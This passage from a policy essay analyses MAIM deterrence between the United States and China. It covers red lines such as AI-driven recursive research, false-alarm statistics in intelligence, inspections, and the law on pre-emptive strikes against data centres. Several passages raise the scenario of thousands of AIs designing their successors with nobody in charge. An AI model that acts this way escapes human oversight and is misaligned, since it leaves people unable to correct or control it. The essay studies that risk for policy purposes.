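Anthropic calls its own threshold "dramatic acceleration". In August it said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the METR report and Anthropic's safety policy that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this conclusion and a projection by Benjamin Todd that Claude could be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that the work could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The projection extends a short trend and could easily be wrong.

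METR's team had access that no foreign government could expect. Even so, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Better spying would not remove this problem, because a government could have every document and still not know whether they described a recursion.

### Salami slicing and gradual change

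Critics point to the problem of salami slicing, in which a rival advances in steps too small for any one to trigger a response. Wildeford and Delaney observe that AI development has no equivalent of an unmistakable nuclear strike. Abecassis expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow smoothly. In later work, Delaney calls even the recursion line "fuzzy and continuous". He suggests that the United States could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs slowly enough that China never saw a clear reason to intervene. The United States need not intend this, since ordinary commercial growth would look much the same.

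Suppose that a rival will reach dominance in a hundred equal steps. Attacking over any one step looks absurd, because the step adds only a hundredth of the danger and the attack risks a war, so a government that judges each step separately will never attack. If it considers the whole series, it has a reason to act at some point, but no obvious reason to choose step 60 over step 59 or 61. It would probably do best to wait until the last moment when sabotage would still work, in case the rival stops on its own. Finding that moment requires good estimates of how fast the rival is moving and how long an attack would delay it.

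Wildeford and Delaney say in a footnote that building a nuclear bomb is itself a red line for countries without recognised nuclear status, and that this line is fairly clear and visible. The contrast with AI can be overdone, because countries also approach a bomb by degrees as they enrich uranium to higher levels, and governments have argued for years about how close Iran was. But inspectors can measure enrichment as a percentage whose meaning physicists agree on, and AI research has no comparable unit.

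In early 2026 Michael Mazarr, the RAND scholar whose work on deterrence Abecassis had used, took the argument further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach different fields at different times. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for great intelligence to produce proportionate gains. Where AI does make discoveries, people must still validate them and factories must make the resulting products, which could take years. He concludes that no single moment would offer one country absolute hegemony, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

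OpenAI's November results fit this picture, since they show large differences in ability even within AI research. The evidence is fairly strong for Mazarr's claim that no moment will stand out, but much weaker for the claim that the outcome will be safe. Small steps can still add up to a decisive lead, particularly if they come faster and faster, and according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the steps do add up, gradual change makes the trigger problem worse, because no event would mark the point at which the danger became real.

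Mazarr accepts that leaders who came to expect a sudden shift in power might be tempted to attack, whether or not they were right. He sees little sign so far that leaders expect such a shift. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

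### Earlier triggers: computing power and chips

Abecassis suggests dealing with the lack of warning by setting the trigger much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Both are physical, and a state could watch for them without interpreting what a model can do. He acknowledges that this would delay some of AI's other benefits.

A limit on computing power has the advantage of being a number, but it would go out of date as developers learned to train the same models with less computing power. In Forethought's example, the computing power needed for a given model halves every 12 months. After three years, a company that kept to the limit could train a model that would originally have needed eight times the limit. If AI tripled the pace of progress, this would take one year. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and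 each reduction would make some existing data centres illegitimate.

Such a limit would also cover a lot of harmless work. Companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run them for customers, so a large total may only mean that a product is popular. A limit on the size of one training run would be narrower, but it would miss much of what Abecassis says can happen after training. In either case the United States and China would have to set the limit above what they already have or agree to give some of it up.

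A trigger based on chip production would give the longest warning. Advanced chip factories are few, expensive and slow to build, and Hendrycks and Khoja believe that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But the same factories also make chips for phones, cars and scientific computing. Much of the most advanced production is in Taiwan, so the triggering act might take place outside both rivals' territory. Such a trigger also would not cover chips that a country had already bought.

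Both triggers are clearer but less credible. China would more readily believe that the United States would act against thousands of AIs building their own successors than that it would risk a war over a half-built factory. An attack that early would also rest on a longer chain of guesses about what the rival would eventually do, which was Gray's worry about preventive war. Earlier triggers suit an agreement signed by both sides, or measures such as export controls, better than they suit the upper rungs of a ladder.

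Hendrycks and Khoja write that if recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, the inspections and other transparency measures they recommend could help states commit to earlier lines with wider margins. They therefore disagree with Abecassis partly about sequence. They would start with the threat of sabotage and use it to obtain transparency, whereas he thinks the threat will not work until there is a line that states can monitor.

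### Whether a vague threat is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. In their view, a state deters a rival by shaping how risky an act appears, which it can do through precise red lines, deliberate ambiguity or continuing talks. Ambiguity has an advantage over precise red lines, because a rival that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it.

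Those who argue that vague threats can deter cite cyberattacks as an example. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. This is some evidence for their view, but rivals may have had no good reason to black out the United States in peacetime. Lesser cyberattacks have become routine despite the threat. A vague threat against AI projects might likewise deter an open sprint for superintelligence without preventing smaller steps.

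With AI, both the act that would trigger a response and the response itself are unclear. By contrast, people would notice a blackout at once, and the American government could assess the damage before deciding what to do. In Delaney's example, nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if incursions always went unpunished. It is clear whether an aircraft has entered NATO airspace, even though the response is uncertain. Over Taiwan, too, only the American response is in doubt.

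They also draw a comparison with law, where deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" still constrain what people do. They add that tax law is one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and that it is particularly fragile. This overstates the contrast, since American tax law lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, including reasonable pay. But they are right that people can obey a standard without knowing its exact limits.

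Loose terms work in law partly because courts interpret them. A judge with no stake in the dispute decides what was reasonable, usually after the event, with evidence from both sides and a record of earlier cases. The loser can often appeal. Under MAIM, the state that feels threatened would decide for itself, before any harm had occurred and with no earlier cases to consult. Its rival would have no reason to accept the decision. The two governments could supply some of what is missing by working through hypothetical cases together in talks, which is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

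A vague threat may deter a rival by leaving it to guess what would trigger an attack, but the government that made the threat still has to decide when to carry it out. It could set a precise line and keep it secret. This would stop the rival from going right up to the line, but the rival might then cross it unknowingly and regard the attack that followed as unprovoked. Officials would also still have to define the line, whether as a percentage of research led by AI, a multiple of the earlier pace or some meaning of "fully autonomous". Public vagueness may even make this worse by letting them put off the choice until a crisis. Whether the danger at that point would be imminent in the legal sense is a separate question.

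As a last resort, Hendrycks and Khoja would use the early rungs to show where the line is, and Delaney also thinks gradual escalation could do this. A rival may well learn from a mild attack that it has done something unacceptable without learning what that was. In the month before the attack, an AI company might have opened a data centre, begun a larger training run and given its agents more freedom. Unless the attacker explained its objection, the company would not know which of these to reverse.

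No single trigger suits the whole ladder. A government can ask questions, open talks or increase its spying on slight evidence, such as an announcement or an unusual purchase of chips, because a mistake would do little harm. Sabotage needs stronger grounds, and a missile strike needs something close to the extreme case that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, in which thousands of AIs design their successors with nobody in charge of them. If Abecassis is right about the speed of a recursion, there may be very little time left to act by then.

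## Establishing that a rival has crossed the line

A government watching for a trigger can make two kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it wrongly believes that its rival has crossed the line and may sabotage a harmless project. In a missed warning, it fails to notice a dangerous one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or American spies might not find out that a Chinese company had adopted a powerful new model design.

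Arnold calls MAIM a necessary starting point, but he doubts that the United States and China can observe each other well enough to avoid both mistakes.

### Why AI progress is hard to observe

It is hard to establish that a rival has crossed the line, partly because the easiest things to watch are poor guides to progress. Arnold thinks that MAIM relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres. New algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that nuclear rivals could count missiles, whereas progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. The problem may be worse for Americans watching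 China. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, limits on the industry and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines of progress.

Speed is another difficulty. Arnold fears that a breakthrough could come before spies have collected the information, analysts have interpreted it and leaders have believed it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Delaney thinks such a sudden jump would be surprising, given how steady progress has been.

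There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. He thinks China can monitor American work more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese work, because security at American companies is lax and a closed, authoritarian state can do more to catch foreign spies. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to download, so the United States can learn a good deal about their capabilities.

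Arnold's last concern is that spying can itself cause a crisis. Botched spy missions nearly led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War, even though the superpowers tacitly tolerated some espionage. With AI, a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up, so the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. The rival also has a motive to spread false information that makes its programme look less advanced.

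### The DeepSeek surprise

Arnold's main example, DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, is now almost two years old. DeepSeek said that R1, a reasoning model, outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and had cost far less to develop than leading American models. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior American officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors.

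This looks like a missed warning, but it is hard to say who missed it. The Cipher Brief notes that most of what American intelligence agencies knew is classified, and that some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024. Chinese media had also been profiling the company and its pursuit of AGI since 2023, and private analysts had written about its abilities. Either the agencies did not see what this information meant or they failed to persuade policymakers.

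Within six months, Americans suspected that they had overestimated DeepSeek after first underestimating it. CFR's *DeepSeek* recounts that some experts quickly called the initial alarm excessive, because the company might have used more money and computing power than it admitted. By June, US officials were increasingly convinced that its capabilities might have been exaggerated and had relied heavily on American technology, according to The Japan Times (2025).

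DeepSeek was also an easy case in one respect, because it published its model and outsiders could test it. A government trying to build superintelligence in secret would not give its rivals that opportunity.

### What the two sides can see now

By late 2026 the United States was putting more effort into tracking Chinese AI. Stan's *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (2026) describes a Washington Post report that a new CIA unit briefs American AI laboratories on where China's work is advancing or struggling. TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) adds that one current and two former officials confirmed the programme. China said it was gravely concerned by the report. The briefings suggest that the CIA thinks its intelligence is useful, but they do not show that it is accurate. They also support Arnold's worry about espionage,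 since the agency is passing what it learns about Chinese companies to their direct competitors.

Public estimates of the AI gap between the US and China vary widely. A CNAS report put China 3 to 12 months behind, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation, *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

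These figures may all be correct, because a difference in test scores is not a delay in months and Ahmed was describing a possible future. But even the CNAS range is too wide to settle whether a lead is dangerous. With a tenfold speed-up, the lead could equal anywhere from two and a half to ten years of ordinary progress.

The same CNAS report urges the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. That would be fast, but an intelligence recursion would take place inside a laboratory before any model was released.

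China probably has a better view of American work. Delaney expects it to follow American projects closely, because it has skilled spies and American security is unlikely to keep them out. The leading American laboratories also publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI. But Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing could therefore have accurate information about an American project and still not recognise that it was leading to superintelligence.

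### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a fairly accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is running a dangerous project. Its intelligence service raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time when such a project exists, and 10 per cent of the time when none does. About two-thirds of alarms would then be false.

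In 1,000 situations like this, the rival would have a dangerous project in 50. The service would detect 45 of them and miss 5. In the other 950 situations there would be nothing to find, but the service would raise 95 false alarms. Of the 140 alarms in total, 45 would be right, or about 32 per cent. The same calculation in symbols is:

P(dangerous project, given an alarm) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.32

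An alarm from the system is about twice as likely to be wrong as right, but an official who hears that the system is "90 per cent accurate" might assume that an alarm is 90 per cent likely to be right.

Better detection would barely help, because even if the service caught every dangerous project, only 34 per cent of its alarms would be right. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For 90 per cent of alarms to be right, the service could raise only 5 false alarms in the 950 harmless situations, or about 0.5 per cent of them.

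The answer also depends on how likely the government thought a dangerous project was to begin with:

| Initial estimate | Alarm is right if the false-alarm rate is 10% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 65% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% | 96% or more | 99% |

No government has a record of past superintelligence projects to calculate that initial estimate from, so it has to rely on judgement. Two officials could read the same report and reasonably reach very different conclusions. An official who already distrusted the rival would find the alarm much more convincing.

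A second alarm from an equally accurate source with unrelated errors would raise the probability from 32 to 81 per cent. But intelligence sources often share their errors. An analyst who tracks chip purchases and another who tracks electricity use could both mistake Arnold's cloud computing service for a huge training run, and their agreement would then add little evidence.

If the service raised no alarm, the chance of a dangerous project would fall from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. That is reassuring only if the service catches nine such projects in ten, which it could hardly know without having seen any.

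### How sure does a state have to be?

How much certainty a government needs depends on what it stands to lose. In a simple model, attacking makes sense if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let P be the probability that the rival's project is dangerous, q the chance that an attack would work, B the loss that a successful attack would avert, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking then pays if P × q × B is greater than C, or:

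P > C / (qB)

Suppose that q is 0.5, and that C is 20 and B is 100 in whatever units the government uses to compare harms. The bar is then 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 40 per cent, so the single alarm in the earlier example, which was right 32 per cent of the time, would not justify an attack. If B is 1,000 instead, the bar falls to 4 per cent. The alarm clears that, but so does the government's initial estimate of 5 per cent, so the government would attack even without any evidence from its spies.

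Raising B again, to 10,000, lowers the probability of a violation at which the government would attack to 0.4 per cent. The probability is still 0.6 per cent after a search finds nothing, so the government would attack even then. If leaders treat the stakes as close to infinite, almost any warning is enough for them to attack, and eventually they would attack without one.

Writers on superintelligence often describe the stakes as enormous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of permanent domination by a rival or the death of everyone. Arnold describes a frightened government that can either wait for better information or attack, and thinks it might judge retaliation to be less harmful than being dominated. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence on AI progress reliable enough to justify starting a war. The model supports his view when the stakes are moderate, but when they are enormous it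 implies that reliable intelligence is unnecessary. That is a good reason to check the model's inputs carefully.

A government that assigns a vast loss to superintelligence (B) should also assign a vast loss to nuclear war, which raises the cost of attacking (C). If B and C both rise tenfold, the threshold returns to 40 per cent. B should also reflect which danger the government has in mind. Arnold points out that security officials use "existential threat" to mean a country's loss of power, which he considers bad but not as bad as human extinction.

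If the chance of success, q, is only 0.1 and the other numbers keep their original values, the bar is 200 per cent, so a government should not attack even if it is certain that the project is dangerous.

The model also assumes that a government must attack now or not at all. If an attack would still work next month, the government can wait for more evidence, so it should require more certainty before attacking now. Waiting will seem to have little value to someone who expects a recursion to take days, and much more to someone who expects it to take a year.

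In practice, B is whatever leaders believe it to be. Karl Mueller of RAND argues, in the same collection as Kreps's paper, that beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast the technology is advancing. He advises a country that leads the race not to oversell AI's military potential when its rival is nervous. But AI companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it. If a rival government takes their claims literally, it will accept weaker evidence as grounds for an attack.

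### Inspection as a source of evidence

Inspections are the most direct way to reduce false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues hope they would help states tell dangerous projects from data centres that serve consumers. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missiles. They also suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that an AI system could examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was keeping to the rules, without revealing any secrets. Arnold objects that such a tool does not yet exist and may not until AI progress has passed a critical point.

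Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the Kreps collection, are more pessimistic, arguing that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors cannot check compliance without learning economic or military secrets. States could accept inspections of nuclear power plants partly because a plant reveals little about a country's conventional forces. An inspector who examined a frontier model's algorithms and training data might learn much more, because companies and armed forces can use the same technology.

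Kreps suggests less intrusive checks, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. These would protect secrets better, but they again rely on poor proxies. An electricity meter can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether the AI running there is answering customers' questions or designing its successor. The checks that states would accept most readily are therefore likely to be the least informative, unless something like the confidential AI inspector works.

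Refusing inspection and fortifying a project would also be weaker evidence of hostile intent than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A company with valuable secrets may refuse inspection whatever it is building, and anyone under attack has a reason to improve their defences. Suppose, again for illustration, that 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 60 per cent of harmless ones would refuse. A refusal would then raise the government's estimate of the chance that the project is dangerous from 5 to only about 7 per cent.

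### Is it circular to demand inspections under threat?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis replies that this is "circular". A threat to attack a rival for crossing a line is credible only if the state can see whether the rival has crossed it. But the state cannot see this without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure.

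Abecassis considers whether a state could get the information it needs by threatening something other than the suspected project, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. The state could carry out such a threat without knowing what was happening inside a laboratory. He says the approach appears to be unprecedented, expects states to resist what would amount to blackmail, and warns that information obtained this way would need the utmost scrutiny. The approach would also take a state straight to the top of the MAIM ladder to get information it needs for the lowest steps.

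Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can start with what each state can do alone, including espionage, and gradually develop into a system of international verification. On this view, a state does not need perfect information to make a threat. With partial knowledge it can make a modest threat, which may win it limited access and so improve its knowledge. This answers the charge of circularity in principle, since spies already provide some information. It is less convincing in practice, because states would make their first threats when their information was worst and false alarms were most common.

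False alarms also weaken the threat. A rival has reason to stay behind the line only if that makes an attack less likely. With the rates in the earlier example, a state that attacked after every alarm would hit 90 per cent of dangerous projects and 10 per cent of harmless ones, so restraint would still be worthwhile. But a state that set B at 10,000 would attack with or without an alarm, so its rival would gain nothing by holding back.

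In a broader reply to critics such as Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Kreps's work supports them. She argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when rivals are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises.

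Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the uncertainty about a rival's progress, but it adds a plan for acting on it. A government that overestimated its rival might otherwise spend more on its own AI or tighten export controls, whereas under MAIM the same mistake could lead to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that frightened governments will attack even without such a plan. Whether MAIM makes false alarms more dangerous therefore depends on how many governments would not otherwise have attacked, and there is very little evidence about that.

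Better visibility into a rival's AI programme would not by itself end the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that have the same information about the benefits and risks of AGI, though neither knows which strategy the other will choose. Both still tend to speed up if the advantage of being first outweighs the risks they see. Inspections could reduce attacks based on mistakes, but they might also confirm that a rival was racing.

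Supporters and critics of MAIM agree that verification is valuable. Delaney thinks any lasting standoff would depend on it, because a state that cannot tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to break out first. States could instead start with an agreement rather than threats. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications.

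A refusal would be much stronger evidence of a dangerous project if the country had agreed to inspections in advance. Countries with harmless projects would already have accepted the loss of secrecy, so few of them would turn inspectors away. If only 5 per cent of them did, while 90 per cent of countries with dangerous projects still refused, a refusal would raise the estimated probability that a project is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 49 per cent, compared with 7 per cent without a prior agreement.

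## Justifying an attack before the rival has attacked

A government could have excellent evidence that its rival had begun an intelligence recursion and still have no right to attack. The law on the use of force mostly concerns what a state has done or is about to do with its weapons, and a state that is training a model has not attacked anyone. This is a greater obstacle on the higher rungs of the ladder, since hardly anyone thinks spying needs the same justification as a missile strike.

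### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. UN News (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the Security Council of this rule on the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026.

The United Nations Charter allows force in only two cases. The Security Council may authorise it to maintain or restore peace, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, stresses that a state relying on Article 51 must explain itself to the Council and bears the burden of justification.

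A government that publishes a ladder threatening missile strikes on data centres could breach the UN Charter's ban on threats of force, even if it never carries them out. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat to use force is illegal if the use of force itself would be.

Article 51 mentions only an attack that "occurs", but many lawyers accept that a state may also act against an imminent one. The usual standard comes from a quarrel over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

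D'Alessandra describes two modern readings of imminence. The narrower reading requires that the enemy's attack be about to happen, while the broader one requires only that the state has reached its "last window of opportunity" to avert it. Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia have all advanced the broader reading, according to Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*.

*Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense* (Bethlehem 2012) gave this reading its best-known form. Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by all the circumstances, including how immediate the threat is, how probable the attack is, whether it would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity, how much damage it would do, and whether the state is likely to get another chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. He was writing about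 terrorist groups, which do not mass troops on a border before they strike. He acknowledged that his principles were controversial even for that purpose, as Lawfare noted when they appeared. Applying them to a government's research programme stretches them much further.

Supporters of the broader reading also accept limits on it. In 2004 the British attorney general said that international law permits force against an imminent attack but not a pre-emptive strike against a more remote threat.

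### The law on each rung

No treaty bans peacetime espionage, although almost every country punishes foreign spies under its own law. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by experts convened by NATO's cyber-defence centre, concludes that spying by computer is not unlawful in itself, but that the way a state does it may be. Governments disagree about which methods are unlawful. In 2024 the African Union said that any unauthorised entry by a state into computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, however little harm it does. Britain has said since 2018 that no such rule exists. Copying a model's weights would therefore be unlawful in the African Union's view, but might not be in Britain's.

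Covert sabotage may amount to unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state over something it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its industrial policy. It is hard to say what choice covert sabotage has forced on a government that thinks the damage was bad luck. The case for coercion is much stronger if the saboteur has published an escalation ladder, because its own threat of worse sabotage unless risky work stopped would be evidence of coercion.

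A state may respond to another state's unlawful act with countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal steps, short of force, meant to make the other state stop. Training a powerful model breaks no general rule of international law, so it would not justify countermeasures by itself. They would become available if the rival had violated an AI treaty or had carried out unlawful sabotage first.

The *Tallinn Manual* treats a cyberattack as a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. The factors include how severe the damage is and how directly it follows from the attack. Stuxnet, the most discussed case, broke Iranian centrifuges, and some of the manual's experts thought it serious enough to be an armed attack. By the same test, code that burned out thousands of AI chips would be a use of force, while an attack that switched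 off a data centre for an afternoon probably would not.

An attack that deletes a model worth billions of dollars without breaking any hardware is harder to classify. In 2019 France and the Netherlands each declined to rule out that a cyber operation without physical damage could be a use of force. The Dutch government was referring to operations that cause very serious economic harm. China has urged caution about applying the law on war to cyberspace at all.

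The rung also affects how the victim may lawfully respond. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice limited "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force, which matters because only an armed attack gives the victim a right to use force in return. The American government has long maintained that any unlawful use of force is enough to give the victim that right. So under the American reading, a Chinese cyberattack that Beijing considered too minor to be an armed attack could entitle the United States to respond with missiles.

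Striking a data centre with missiles or destroying it with hidden explosives is a use of force by any definition and almost certainly an armed attack. Secrecy may spare the attacker from retaliation, but it does not make the act lawful. The attacker would need either a claim of self-defence or the Security Council's permission, which the United States, China and Russia can each veto.

The top of the MAIM ladder, where states attack or threaten things unrelated to AI, is the hardest to justify. Self-defence permits force only to stop or prevent an attack, so it would not cover bombing a port to punish a government for its AI project. On similar grounds, an analysis for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania condemned Iran's counterattacks after an Israeli attack. Iran had been the victim of an unlawful attack, but its response was punitive and could not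 be expected to make it safer, and the law prohibits armed reprisals.

### Osirak and Iran

The closest precedents for striking a rival's technology are attacks on nuclear programmes. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, it in effect made a last-opportunity argument. It said that Iraq intended to make atomic bombs and that the reactor would soon be running, after which an attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

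In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously and strongly condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, writing in Just Security in June 2025, cite the case as evidence that force against a non-imminent future threat is unlawful. The United States voted for the resolution but gave a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left some room for an attack after diplomacy had failed.

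Opinion was more divided in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Both seemed to argue, in D'Alessandra's account, that this was the last chance to stop an Iranian bomb, and experts disagreed about whether the facts supported them. Cohen and Shany suggested in the Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* that Israel might be relying on a different argument, that it was already at war with Iran and so did not need a new justification for each attack. Governments also disagreed, with the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reporting that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, described the American strikes as alleviating a grave threat, while Russia's foreign ministry called them a gross violation of international law.

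The attack of 28 February 2026 had less legal support. Israel called it "preventive", a description with no basis in international law according to *Neither preemptive nor legal*, published by the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs. US and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva two days earlier and agreed to continue talks. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that Iran was not about to attack Israel or the United States "even on the broadest possible understanding of imminence". More than 100 experts reached a similar conclusion in a letter reproduced in Globeistan's *Over 100 international law experts warn*.

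American officials gave several justifications for attacking Iran, including its missiles, its nuclear ambitions, its support for terrorism and the defence of Israel. An article on the Jewish Virtual Library defends the war as the latest round of an armed conflict already under way. D'Alessandra replies that there had been no active hostilities between the United States and Iran immediately before the attack. She concludes that the war was unlawful on the evidence available in March. Cohen and Shany had taken the nuclear threat seriously as a justification in 2025, but thought it weaker in 2026 because the earlier bombing had set Iran's programme back.

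PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reported that most of the Council's 15 members did not explicitly condemn the United States and Israel. Soon afterwards the Council condemned Iran's "egregious" attacks on neighbouring Gulf states, according to a United Nations meeting record. Some governments criticised the US-Israeli strikes more directly. Norway said that they did not meet the legal threshold for a pre-emptive attack, and Spain rejected them as unilateral, according to Shafaq News' *World powers split over US-Israel strikes, Iran retaliation*.

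In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Shany and Cohen ask whether other states' mild reaction to the attack on Iran points to a revived right of "self-preservation", under which a state could use force against a threat to its existence without waiting for an imminent attack. They would find such a revival highly problematic. *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply to them, attributes the silence to fear of the United States and hope that the war would turn out well. Its most persuasive point is that neither attacker proposed a rule that it would want other states to use.

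The bombing of Iran in 2026 could reassure a state considering an attack on an AI programme, since an attacker with a veto and powerful friends may escape formal censure. But doubts about the bombing's legality had practical effects. D'Alessandra reports that many American allies refused to let the United States launch attacks from bases on their territory, and that others would join only in defensive operations. A campaign against data centres across China would probably need more help from allies than the bombing of Iran did, and would have a weaker legal case.

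### Applying the tests to a training run

The case for attacking a rival that is only training a model would be weaker than the case for attacking Iran, which had a long record of violence against Israel and the United States. The rival may have no such record, and the attacker could not plausibly claim that the two countries were already at war.

On the narrow reading, a training run is far from an imminent attack. The run would first have to succeed, the resulting AI would have to help produce a decisive weapon, and the rival's leaders would have to decide to use it. The attacker cannot point to an order from the rival's leaders to attack, and perhaps not even to a plan for an attack.

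Some of Bethlehem's factors are more favourable to a state that attacks first. The damage could be enormous, and a state that waited might never get another chance, particularly if superintelligence let its rival disable its nuclear forces. But the threat is not immediate, nobody can put a reliable probability on the attack, and there is no continuing pattern of armed activity. The last-opportunity reading relaxes the requirement about when a state may respond to an armed attack, but it applies only if such an attack is coming, and the prospect of becoming weaker than a rival is not an armed attack.

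To justify attacking first, Hendrycks and Khoja describe a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to other states' existence. In an earlier paper, Hendrycks and colleagues used the more accurate term "preventive sabotage". If the danger lies in what a rival could do once it has an overwhelming advantage, then the advantage is imminent, rather than an attack.

The strongest case for self-defence would involve much more than AI training. Suppose a government was using thousands of AIs to design a weapon against its rival's submarines, was preparing its own missile forces, and had told its generals to expect an attack within weeks. If the rival learned of this, it could make a serious argument for self-defence even under the *Caroline* standard. Its evidence would include the orders and the missile preparations as well as the AI project.

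The second test is necessity, which the ladder helps a state to meet. A government that had first tried warnings, talks and milder measures could show that it had sought alternatives before bombing. However, the law does not require the rival to tolerate unlawful sabotage just because something worse would follow. The attacker would also have to explain why sanctions, export controls or an offer of mutual inspection could not have worked. If it attacked after the rival had offered to admit inspectors, its claim would look much like the one Israel made over Osirak, which the United States rejected.

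The attack must also be proportionate to the threat, meaning that it uses no more force than defence requires. Interrupting one training run is easier to defend than destroying every large data centre in a country, and both are easier to defend than hitting a capital city. An attack that fails the first two tests is unjustified even if it is proportionate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that threatening sabotage "can be a proportionate and justifiable response" to a bid for complete power. That may fairly describe the size of the response, but even a small attack on a state that has attacked no one needs a legal basis.

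### Data centres that civilians also use

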